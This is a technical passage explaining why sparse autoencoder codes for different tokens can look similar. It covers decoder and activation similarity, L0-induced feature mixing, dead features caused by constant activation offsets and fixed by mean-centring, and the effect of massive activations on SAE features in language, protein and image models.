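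$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. This is the cosine of two columns, and it lies between 0 and 1 because codes have no negative entries.

Codes can be similar to one another even when most features are not. In the always-on population, where every token activates the same 4 large features and 60 small ones chosen at random, two codes have a cosine of 0.96. The 4 large features have an activation similarity of 1 with one another, but they form only 6 of the 4.7 million pairs of features, so the average pair has a similarity of about 0.02, the same as two small features.

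Features can also have similar activ ​ations when the codes of different tokens are dissimilar. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features that form 500 duplicate pairs, and each token activates one pair at random. The activation similarity within each pair is 1, but two tokens have the same code with probability 1/500, so the mean code cosine is 0.002.

### Decoder similarity and activation similarity are independent

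Two features can write the same vector without firing together, or fire together while writing dissimilar vectors. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this by constructing one SAE at each extreme, both with perfect reconstruction. The table shows a small version of each SAE, with two tokens and two features.

| | "Split" SAE | "Paired" SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the two tokens | (1, 0) and (3, 0) | (1, 1) and (3, 3) |
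| Decoder directions | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Codes of the two tokens | (1, 0) and (0, 3) | (1, 1) and (3, 3) |
| Decoder cosine | 1 | 0 |
| Activation similarity | 0 | 1 |
| Code cosine | 0 | 1 |

In the split SAE, one feature represents weak activations along a direction and the other represents strong activations along the same direction. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce exactly these codes with raw scores of $1.5 - 0.5z$ and $1.5z - 1.5$, where $z$ is the first entry of the activation. The two features then have opposite encoder directions (cosine −1) but identical decoder directions. The codes of the two tokens are perpendicular, even though their activations point exactly the same way.

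The proposition shows only what is possible, but trained SAEs contain feature pairs close to the split case. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two features in an SAE with about 65,000 features trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a cosine of only 0.21. They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample and fired together 7 times, a support overlap of 0.02. Adding either decoder direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active raised the score of the same target word by a similar amount, and the two resulting changes in the model's output had a cosine of 0.94.

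The paper calls this pattern feature sharding. On average, 21.5% of feature pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly at positions where the other also fired. Like other duplication, sharding probably lowers the cosine between codes, though the study did not compare whole codes.

Two features can have a high decoder cosine and still affect the model differently. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if only the second entry affects the later layers, the two features push the output in opposite directions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for small changes, where the model's response is approximately linear.

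### When similar codes give similar reconstructions

The decoder turns codes into reconstructions, so it determines whether a similarity between codes survives. Leave out the decoder bias, which adds the same vector to every reconstruction. The reconstruction of token $a$ is then $r_a = W_{\text{dec}} f(a)$, and the dot product of two reconstructions is

$$r_a \cdot r_b = f(a)^\top G\, f(b), \qquad G = W_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}}$$

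The matrix $G$ is called the Gram matrix. Its entry $G_{jk}$ is the dot product of decoder directions $d_j$ and $d_k$. If every direction has length one, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are the decoder cosines. Separating them gives

$$r_a \cdot r_b = \underbrace{\sum_j f_j(a)\, f_j(b)}_{\text{dot product of the codes}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq k} f_j(a)\, f_k(b)\, G_{jk}}_{\text{cross-terms}}$$

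If all the decoder directions are perpendicular, the cross-terms are zero and two reconstructions have the same cosine similarity as their codes. An SAE with more features than activation dimensions cannot meet this condition, because an $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ perpendicular directions.

In the four-feature SAE, "river" and "seven" have perpendicular codes, but their reconstructions have a cosine of 0.25. This is because feature 4 (strength 1 on "river") and feature 2 (strength 2 on "seven") have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.8, which adds the only cross-term to the dot product of the reconstructions, 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

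Random overlaps between decoder directions do little harm, because positive and negative cross-terms mostly cancel. In 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2b's activations, they shift the cosine between two reconstructions by about 0.02. A small overlap with the same sign everywhere has a much larger effect. Suppose that every pair of decoder directions has a cosine of 0.05 and that two tokens each activate 64 features at strength 1, with none in common. Their codes have a cosine of 0. The dot product of the reconstructions is 64 × 64 × 0.05 = 204.8, and the squared length of each is 64 + 64 × 63 × 0.05 = 265.6, so the reconstructions have a cosine of

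$$\frac{204.8}{265.6} = 0.77$$

Similar codes can also produce dissimilar reconstructions if the shared features cancel. If the four-feature SAE had a fifth feature with direction (−1, 0, 0), and features 1 and 5 both fired at strength 10 on every token, the codes of "river" and "seven" would have a cosine of 0.97. But the two shared contributions would add up to zero, so the reconstructions would still have a cosine of 0.25. Training should discourage this exact cancellation, because both features count against sparsity and together contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

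More realistically, a similarity between activations can move from the codes into the dictionary. The activations (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.94. An SAE with one feature along each axis gives them the codes (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 3), so the code cosine is 0.94 and the decoder cosines are zero. An SAE with one feature pointing along each activation gives them the codes (10.2, 0) and (0, 10.4), so the code cosine is zero and the decoder cosine is 0.94. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. A low code cosine is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has separated what tokens share from what distinguishes them, unless the decoder directions are also distinct.

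### Too low an L0 mixes features together

The number of features an SAE may use per token affects how similar its decoder directions become. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, measure this with the average absolute cosine over all pairs of the $m$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j<k} \lvert \cos(d_j, d_k) \rvert$$

They tested it on synthetic activations made from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at that value. At an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture of several true ones. At an L0 of 18, some learned features were also mixtures, but many were still correct.

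SAEs mix features at a low L0 because mixing improves reconstruction. Suppose that feature A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with feature B on another 40%, always at strength 1, and that the SAE can use only one feature per token. If its direction is exactly A, it misses B whenever both occur, and the average squared error is 0.4. A direction made of 0.6 parts A and 0.4 parts B, scaled to length one, reconstructs A alone slightly worse but the combination much better, so the average error falls to 0.154. In the experiment with 50 features and an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed features had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features.

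Decoder directions become similar when many of them absorb part of the same common feature. If directions $j$ and $k$ contain components $\gamma_j$ and $\gamma_k$ of that feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is $\gamma_j\gamma_k$. Features that tend not to occur together mix with a negative sign, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses absolute values.

The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved down to 11 still learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

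The true features of real language models are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near the same point. The curve for Llama had a clear minimum, but one curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range. $c_{\text{dec}}$ is therefore better for ruling out an L0 that is far too low than for finding the best one. It also agreed imperfectly with probing performance, particularly at high L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

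None of this measures how similar codes are. The always-on features could have perpendicular decoder directions, and so a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of zero, while the mean code cosine was 0.96. A very low L0 might even make codes look more distinct, by replacing one frequent feature with a component spread across many decoder directions. A higher L0 doesn't have to make codes more similar either. With 200 of 32,768 features active, the expected cosine between random binary codes is only 0.006.

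### Averages hide near-duplicates

An SAE with 32,768 features has 537 million pairs of decoder directions. A thousand pairs of exact duplicates would raise the average cosine by about 0.000002, far too little to notice, so researchers look for duplicates by checking each direction's nearest neighbour.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) suspected that SAEs might waste features on continuous concepts. Some concepts occupy a curve or surface of directions, called a feature manifold, rather than a single direction. An SAE can cover a circle, for example, with many features that each respond to a short arc. If 24 feature directions are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Nearby points on the circle can activate different features and so receive quite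 different codes, even though those features are nearly parallel.

Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, showed little sign of this on a large scale. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, nearest-neighbour cosines were well above the level expected for random directions, but few were extreme. Some of the SAEs had 10 to 100 features with a cosine above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these in one SAE with 262,000 features and found that each one's nearest neighbour was dead, never firing in over 250 million tokens. These near-duplicates therefore had no effect on the cosine between codes.

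In Inception-v1, an image-recognition model, by contrast, a meaningful fraction of the SAE's 7,680 features had a very close neighbour. These features could be pieces of a manifold or plain duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent. Decoder directions alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. Activation patterns could help, since duplicates that fire together look different from features that each cover part of a range.

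### Encoder similarity and the ultra-low-frequency cluster

Encoder directions can also be redundant, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that redundancy should be judged by decoder directions. The decoder determines what a feature adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder mainly determines when it fires. A feature's encoder and decoder directions often differ, and the median angle between them ranged from 24° to 50° across the SAE families in the study. Decoder similarity also tracked meaning to some extent, since features with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar written explanations (a rank correlation of 0.42).

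According to the paper, sparsity should also remove encoder redundancy by itself. If two features have the same encoder direction and fire on the same tokens at the same strength, one feature could replace both. Its decoder direction would be the sum of the original two, so the reconstruction would not change and the code would be sparser. No comparable effect removes the redundancy between two features that write the same vector on different tokens.

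The argument about merging describes the best possible SAE, which training does not always reach, and assumes that the two features have matching biases. In practice, encoder directions can converge closely. In 2023, Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer language model and found that about 60% of the SAE's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Within this ultra-low-frequency cluster, 97.5% of the encoder directions had a cosine above 0.95 with the cluster's mean direction. A second SAE with a different random seed produced a cluster with almost the same mean direction (a cosine of 0.96).

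Nanda could not work out what the direction represented. Removing the whole cluster lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. A new SAE whose weights were forced to be perpendicular to the direction formed another cluster along a different one. The sparsity penalty may have done little to merge these features because they fired so rarely that they added little to it, though the replication did not test that explanation.

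The encoder collapsed, but the decoder directions in the cluster remained varied, with little of their variance along any single direction. The collapse also barely affected the codes of ordinary tokens, because the clustered features were almost always zero. On the rare occasions when these features were active, they tended to activate together, and one input activated 95% of them. Such tokens are too rare to have much effect on the mean code cosine, even if their codes are identical.

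The same encoder directions could produce crowded codes with some biases and not with others. Suppose 1,000 features share one encoder direction, whose dot product with the activation is 2 on ordinary tokens and 12 on a few rare ones. With a bias of −10, the scores before the ReLU are −8 and 2, so the features fire only on the rare tokens. With a bias of zero, all 1,000 features fire on every token, even though the encoder cosines are the same. Whether codes crowd together depends on how the encoder directions and biases combine with what the activations of all tokens have in common.

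## How can a constant offset in the activations make the same features fire on every token?

In many networks, the activations of all tokens share a large constant part. A few dimensions may stay near a large fixed value whatever the input, while the others vary around zero. This constant part raises or lowers a feature's raw score by the same amount on every token. If the amount is large enough, it determines whether the feature fires, regardless of the token's content.

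Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out this mechanism to explain dead features. With identical settings, their SAEs had almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% of features were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The same mechanism also produces features that are always active, which could make the codes of different tokens point in similar directions.

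### Splitting the raw score into a shift and a signal

Let $\mu$ be the average activation over all tokens. Before training, the SAE's biases are zero, so a feature with encoder direction $w_i$ has the raw score $w_i \cdot x$. Writing the activation as $\mu + (x - \mu)$ splits the score in two:

$$z_i(x) = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

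A constant offset adds the same amount to a feature's score on every token, while the rest of the score depends on the token's content. Suppose the first dimension of every activation is close to 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature's encoder direction has 0.01 as its first entry, that dimension adds about 10 to its score on every token. The other dimensions together typically add or subtract about 1, so the feature always fires. If the first entry is −0.01, the feature never fires. Whether a feature fires depends on the rest of the activation only if its first entry is very close to zero.

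Simon and colleagues measure the strength of the offset by the outlier severity,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Encoder directions start out as random unit vectors. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of such a vector with a fixed vector $v$ approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across features, and the signals have a typical standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Measured in units of the signal's standard deviation, the raw score is

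$$\gamma\, t_i + g_i(x)$$

Here $t_i$ is the feature's standardised alignment with the mean, which is fixed at initialisation, and $g_i(x)$ is the signal, which changes from token to token. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The number of dimensions cancels out, so a given $\gamma$ has the same effect in a network with 384 dimensions as in one with 4,096. The offset also has the same effect whether it comes from one dimension with a mean of 1,000 or from ten with means of 316.

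### How many features are dead before training starts

In a ReLU SAE, a feature is dead if no token has a signal strong enough to lift its score above zero. Among $N$ tokens, the strongest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 100,000 tokens that Simon and colleagues used, $C$ is 4.26. A feature is therefore dead if $\gamma t_i$ is below $-C$, and the expected share of dead features is

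$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

This gives $\Phi(-1.42)$, or about 8%, at $\gamma = 3$ and $\Phi(-0.28)$, or about 39%, at $\gamma = 15$. Because the distribution of alignments is symmetric, an equal share of features has $\gamma t_i$ above $C$ and fires on every token.

A TopK SAE sets a higher bar, since a feature must rank among the $k$ largest scores on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ between features far more than the signals do, so the bar is at nearly the same height on every token. It corresponds to the alignment that only $k$ of the $n$ features exceed, $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. A feature is dead if even its strongest signal leaves it below the bar:

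$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. The expected share is about 84% ($\Phi(1.00)$) at $\gamma = 3$ and about 98% ($\Phi(2.13)$) at $\gamma = 15$. These shares include the features that ReLU alone would kill.

| Share of features at initialisation | γ = 3 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU: never fire | 8% | 39% |
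| ReLU: fire on every token | 8% | 39% |
| ReLU: depend on the token | 84% | 22% |
| TopK: never fire | 84% | 98% |

As $\gamma$ grows further, the ReLU death rate approaches 50% and the TopK death rate approaches $1 - k/n$, or 99.2%. At that limit, the same 64 features fire on every token.

The formulas assume random encoder directions, zero biases, roughly independent tokens and normally distributed signals. The TopK formula also assumes that the activation threshold barely changes, and it matches synthetic data closely only above $\gamma = 3$. Real activations can have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, the strongest signal along a random direction was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the predicted 4.3, enough to activate some features that the ReLU formula counts as dead. Simon and colleagues therefore treat the ReLU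 formula as an upper bound on the number of dead features.

### From shared winners to similar codes

Simon and colleagues counted dead features and did not measure the cosine between codes, so the following is an inference from their model. Suppose that the same $k$ features win on every token. Each nonzero entry of a code is then proportional to $\gamma t_i + g_i(x)$. In the dot product of two unrelated tokens' codes, the signals average out and each feature contributes about $\gamma^2 t_i^2$. In the squared length of a code, the signal adds 1 to that. The expected cosine is therefore about

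$$\frac{\gamma^2 t^2}{\gamma^2 t^2 + 1}$$

where $t$ is a typical winner's alignment with the mean. With 64 winners out of 8,192 features, $t$ is about 2.8, and the cosine at $\gamma = 15$ is 0.999.

That figure is somewhat too high because the set of active features varies between tokens. At $\gamma = 15$, about 11 of the 64 features with the largest shifts exceed the activation threshold by less than one standard deviation of the signal, so some of them fall below it on any given token. Accounting for this variation in the same model lowers the expected cosine to 0.92. At $\gamma = 3$ the correction is much larger, since two tokens share only about half of their active features.

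For a ReLU SAE no such correction is needed. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017), in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, studied wide ReLU layers with random weights and zero biases, which is what a ReLU SAE's encoder is before training. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, the layer's outputs have a cosine of

$$\frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

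For two unrelated tokens whose activations are about equally far from the mean, $\cos\theta$ is about $\gamma^2/(\gamma^2 + 1)$. The table gives the results of both calculations for SAEs at initialisation, with 64 of 8,192 features active in the TopK case.

| γ | Cosine of activations | Cosine of ReLU codes | Cosine of TopK codes | Active TopK features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1% |
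| 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 53% |
| 15 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.92 | 90% |

When the activations of different tokens point in similar directions, their codes therefore do too. An untrained ReLU encoder preserves this similarity almost unchanged when $\gamma$ is high. TopK separates the codes considerably at moderate $\gamma$ but much less at $\gamma = 15$. Most of the active features at $\gamma = 15$ are the same on both tokens, unlike in the always-on population, so support overlap is also high.

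A high rate of dead features is indirect evidence that the codes of different tokens point the same way, because an offset that keeps most features from firing also makes the rest fire on nearly every token.

### Does γ predict dead features in real networks?

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on synthetic activations with a single outlier dimension. Death rates rose steadily with $\gamma$, and the ReLU rates closely followed the predicted curve. Changing the spread of the activations while holding the mean fixed produced the same curves as changing the mean, which supports using the ratio.

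They then measured untrained SAEs on 454 combinations of model and layer, drawn from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Only 87 of the combinations came from language models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the death rate was 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU, with no parameters fitted to the data. But neighbouring layers of the same model tend to be similar, so these results provide less evidence than 454 independent measurements would.

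Simon and colleagues normalised each token's activation before computing $\gamma$. Otherwise, a few tokens with very long activations inflate $\sigma$ and make the offset look mild, although the length of a token's activation does not affect how its features' scores rank. Without normalising, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, an image model, was −0.61, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In GPT-2, normalising raised the measured $\gamma$ by a factor of 2.5 in the median layer.

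### Why training removes the offset slowly

The SAEs in the study subtract a bias vector $b$ from the activation before encoding and add it back after decoding. If training moved $b$ to $\mu$, the shift would vanish. In synthetic experiments, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. At $\gamma = 20$, it had reached only about 90% after 2 million steps. At $\gamma \geq 30$, it had reached only 50–70% by then, and 75–90% of features were still dead.

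The bias learns the mean slowly, partly because the features learn it first. A change in an encoder weight is multiplied by the large activation, so its effect grows with the offset, while the effect of a change in the bias does not. Once the features reconstruct the mean, little error remains to push the bias towards it. When Simon and colleagues trained only the bias at $\gamma = 20$, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When they trained the features too, it reached only 87% after a million steps.

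Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the offset as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of their SAEs' features were dead at the start. But the length of the mean is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. (The 72% for AlphaFold3 comes from a separate comparison that included a search over learning rates.)

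The slow bias also matters for the codes, though this is again an inference. To reconstruct activations accurately, the features must supply, on every token, the part of the offset that the bias has not absorbed. If $\gamma = 20$ and the bias has captured 90% of the mean, the remaining offset is equivalent to $\gamma = 2$. With the bias subtracted, accurate reconstructions of two unrelated tokens would then have a cosine of about 0.8. Their codes would probably be similar too, although an SAE could in principle supply the same offset with different features on different tokens.

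Features that TopK excludes recover much faster. The features aligned with the mean first grow stronger as they learn to reconstruct it, then weaken, which lowers the activation other features need to be selected. At $\gamma = 20$ this took about 200,000 steps, even with the bias frozen. Codes might then share fewer features but still have a high cosine, if a few strong features still reconstructed the mean.

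Features with negative scores on every token receive no gradient and recover only when the bias moves. When the bias was frozen, they stayed dead for the whole run. The falling bar also pushes the scores of some living features below zero, which Simon and colleagues call collateral death. These new deaths cancelled about half of the gain from features becoming competitive again at $\gamma = 20$, and nearly all of it at $\gamma = 30$.

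### Why the AuxK loss does not fix it

AuxK, introduced by Gao and colleagues, is a common remedy for dead features. It trains the highest-scoring dead features, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the rest of the SAE. This extra loss usually has a weight of 1/32. But AuxK applies a ReLU before this reconstruction, so a feature with a negative score still receives no gradient. Simon and colleagues also found that AuxK barely changed how fast the bias approached the mean.

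AuxK helps by preventing collateral death. It gives a gradient to features that score above zero but miss the top $k$, which keeps their scores from falling below zero as the selection threshold drops. This worked well up to a $\gamma$ of about 20. At higher values, most of the features with negative scores had been dead from the start, so AuxK had fewer deaths to prevent.

AuxK can sometimes overcome a severe offset, but not reliably. In one synthetic experiment at $\gamma = 40$, it took about 800,000 steps to reduce dead features to about the same level as removing the offset did. In another at the same $\gamma$, with a larger dictionary, more than 84% of features stayed dead at every learning rate except the highest.

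### Subtracting the mean

Mean-centring removes the offset before training. Setting the bias to $\mu$ at the start has the same effect as subtracting the mean from every activation:

$$z_i(x) = w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Centring removes the shift, so every feature's score varies around zero. Without any auxiliary loss, it reduced the share of features dead at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. The benefit lasted through training on layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8. There, about 75% of features were dead at the end of training in the uncentred SAE and about 25% in the one with AuxK, while the share stayed near zero in the centred SAE. In the model of codes above, centring corresponds to setting $\gamma$ to zero, which lowers the expected cosine between untrained TopK codes to about 0.01.

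Subtracting the arithmetic mean can give most tokens a new offset. This happened in four of the 19 models, where a small number of tokens with extreme activations pulled the mean away from where most tokens lie. At layer 16 of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of features were dead at initialisation without centring, 89% after subtracting the arithmetic mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all activations. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median by default.

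Centring also improved the features on the high-offset models they tested. On ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts a single feature could detect with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.7.

| Features in the SAE | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

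The smallest centred SAE found more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, the average cosine between each true feature and the closest learned one was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. On ESM3, centring also doubled the number of features whose strongest inputs were clearly alike according to a separate protein model. On the image model DINOv3, almost no features passed a similar test without centring, but most of the dictionary scored above zero with it.

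None of these tests compared the codes of different tokens. A centred SAE has many more live features, which alone could explain the improvement. But having fewer dead features does not guarantee better features. Rescaling each activation to a standard length reduced dead features on ESM3 to about 20%, yet the resulting SAE found fewer concepts than the one with no preprocessing.

### Dead features that remain after centring

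Centring is not enough when activations vary almost entirely along a few directions. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Features aligned with those components have much larger signals than the others, so TopK selects them almost every time. Centring reduced the share of features dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. In the first layer of four other models, three of proteins and one of images, 21–26% of features were dead at initialisation after centring. Whitening, which equalises the variance in all directions, left none of these features dead at initialisation.

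Such activations could still produce crowded codes, though in a different pattern. If one direction dominates, tokens on the same side of the mean would tend to activate the same features, and tokens on opposite sides would tend to activate different ones. The mean code cosine would then be moderate, but many pairs would have nearly identical codes, much as in the half-on population.

Low-rank activations also occur in language models. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that the outputs of attention layers effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and updates. In SAEs with a million features trained on attention outputs, 87% of the features were dead. Initializing the features inside the subspace that the activations use reduced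 this to below 1%. A high share of dead features therefore does not by itself show that the activations have a constant offset.

Features can also die during training even if none were dead at the start, for example if the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high. A low death rate can be misleading. A centred JumpReLU SAE on AlphaFold3 had no dead features, but more than 640 were active on each input instead of the intended 64.

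### How far this applies to language models

The severe cases in the study are mostly protein, genome and image models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead features on every language model they examined. In the middle of GPT-2, $\gamma$ is below 1, so even an untrained TopK SAE should give unrelated tokens codes with an average cosine of no more than about 0.13, and a bias can learn an offset of that size within an ordinary training run. A constant offset is therefore a weak explanation for crowded codes in fully trained SAEs on these language models.

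Offsets do affect some language-model layers at the start of training. Without centring, the share of features dead at initialisation was 33% at layer 11 of GPT-2, 10% at layer 18 of Pythia-410M and 68% at layer 5 of ModernBERT. Centring reduced all three to zero. The study included only five language models, all small by current standards, so it does not show how large $\gamma$ is in the models in use today.

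One newer model has an offset that grows as the model trains. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, tracked the length of the mean activation in Qwen3-0.6B relative to the root-mean-square length of all activations. This ratio, $R$, converts directly to outlier severity:

$$\gamma = \frac{R}{\sqrt{1 - R^2}}$$

An $R$ of 0.71 corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, and an $R$ of 0.95 to $\gamma = 3$. The ratio generally rose during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Late in training, almost every token in the deepest layer had a positive cosine with the mean. Cao and colleagues studied low-precision arithmetic and trained no SAEs, so their results show that the offset exists but not how it affects codes.

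Many SAEs also start with the offset removed. Bricken and colleagues initialised the bias at the centre of the activations, and Gao and colleagues also centred theirs. According to Simon and colleagues, some later Anthropic SAEs omitted this step. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs on text embeddings that started from the geometric median and had no dead features at the end of training. Those SAEs also used AuxK, so we can't tell how much centring contributed.

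An always-on feature in a trained language-model SAE may have a cause other than a constant offset. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that some features that fire on more than 10% of tokens may carry real meaning. A single direction can also dominate the activations after centring. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) subtracted the mean before training SAEs on ten language models. In the middle layers, 70–99.9% of the remaining variance lay along one direction, because a few token positions had extremely large activations.

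## How do a few very large activations shape the codes?

Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset, but it does not help when a few tokens have activations tens or hundreds of times longer than the rest. Most of the variance then lies along the one direction that separates those tokens from the others. An SAE reconstructs that direction with a small group of features, and the codes of these tokens use almost only those features. Their codes are therefore probably nearly identical, although the tokens are too rare to affect the mean code cosine much.

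### Where massive activations come from

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in a language model can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations appear in two fixed dimensions, at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. Their size barely depends on the input, so they work like a bias. They also appear at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention whatever their meaning.

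Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through the blocks of Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle of the network until a few late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at block 4 of 64 and disappear at block 62. The feed-forward block creates them by roughly squaring the part of its input that lies along one direction, so it amplifies only the few tokens whose activations point that way.

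The affected dimensions rise together in almost fixed proportions, so two massive activations can differ in length but barely in direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that their direction stays stable after the layer that creates them, and that this stability makes the model's representations less diverse.

### How 1% of tokens can supply 99% of the variance

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of tokens lies a distance $A$ from the rest along one direction, and that the other directions have a total variance of $s^2$. The gap between the two groups produces a variance of $p(1-p)A^2$ along the first direction, so that direction's share of the total is

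$$\frac{p(1-p)A^2}{p(1-p)A^2 + s^2}$$

If 1% of tokens lie $100s$ from the rest, the share is 99/(99 + 1), or 99%. Centring does not change this, because it shifts both groups by the same amount.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a similar result for uncentred activations. If the first token has squared length $M$ and the others have combined squared length $R$, the top singular value's share is at least $M/(M+R)$. To test the cause, they removed the feed-forward output that creates the massive activation in Llama-3-8B, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

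A few massive activations can thus explain why PC1 holds 70–99.9% of the middle-layer variance in the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 5% in the embeddings, 93% by layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation. It stayed at about 5% or below in untrained copies of the model. The massive activations sit in different places in different models, as PC1's share shows when the first position of each text is left out:

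| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first positions excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% |

In Gemma-2-2B, excluding all special tokens as well reduced the share to 15%.

PC1 contains little information about a text's content. On four text-classification tasks, classifiers reached 38–40% accuracy with PC1 alone and 79–86% with the full activation. Removing PC1 from the activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The language model still depends on PC1. Replacing its value with the overall average raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but using the average for each token position left the loss at 2.60. So in Llama, PC1 mostly marks the start of the text.

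### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Take a massive activation of (100, 0), with PC1 along the first axis. An SAE can rebuild it exactly with one feature or with a pair whose second entries cancel:

| Features | Decoder directions | Strengths | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned feature | (1, 0) | 100 | 100 |
| Two features at 45° to PC1 | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 70.7 each | 141 |
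| Two features at 60° to PC1 | (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) | 100 each | 200 |

Any angle below 90° works, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. TopK limits only the number of active features, so if it allows at least two, the training loss is zero for every row of the table. The random starting weights can then decide which solution an SAE learns. With a third dimension, another run could use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). These directions have a cosine of 0.25 with the 60° pair in the table, so a comparison of the two runs would find no match. Delisle and Tan call this tiling and call the partly aligned features tiles.

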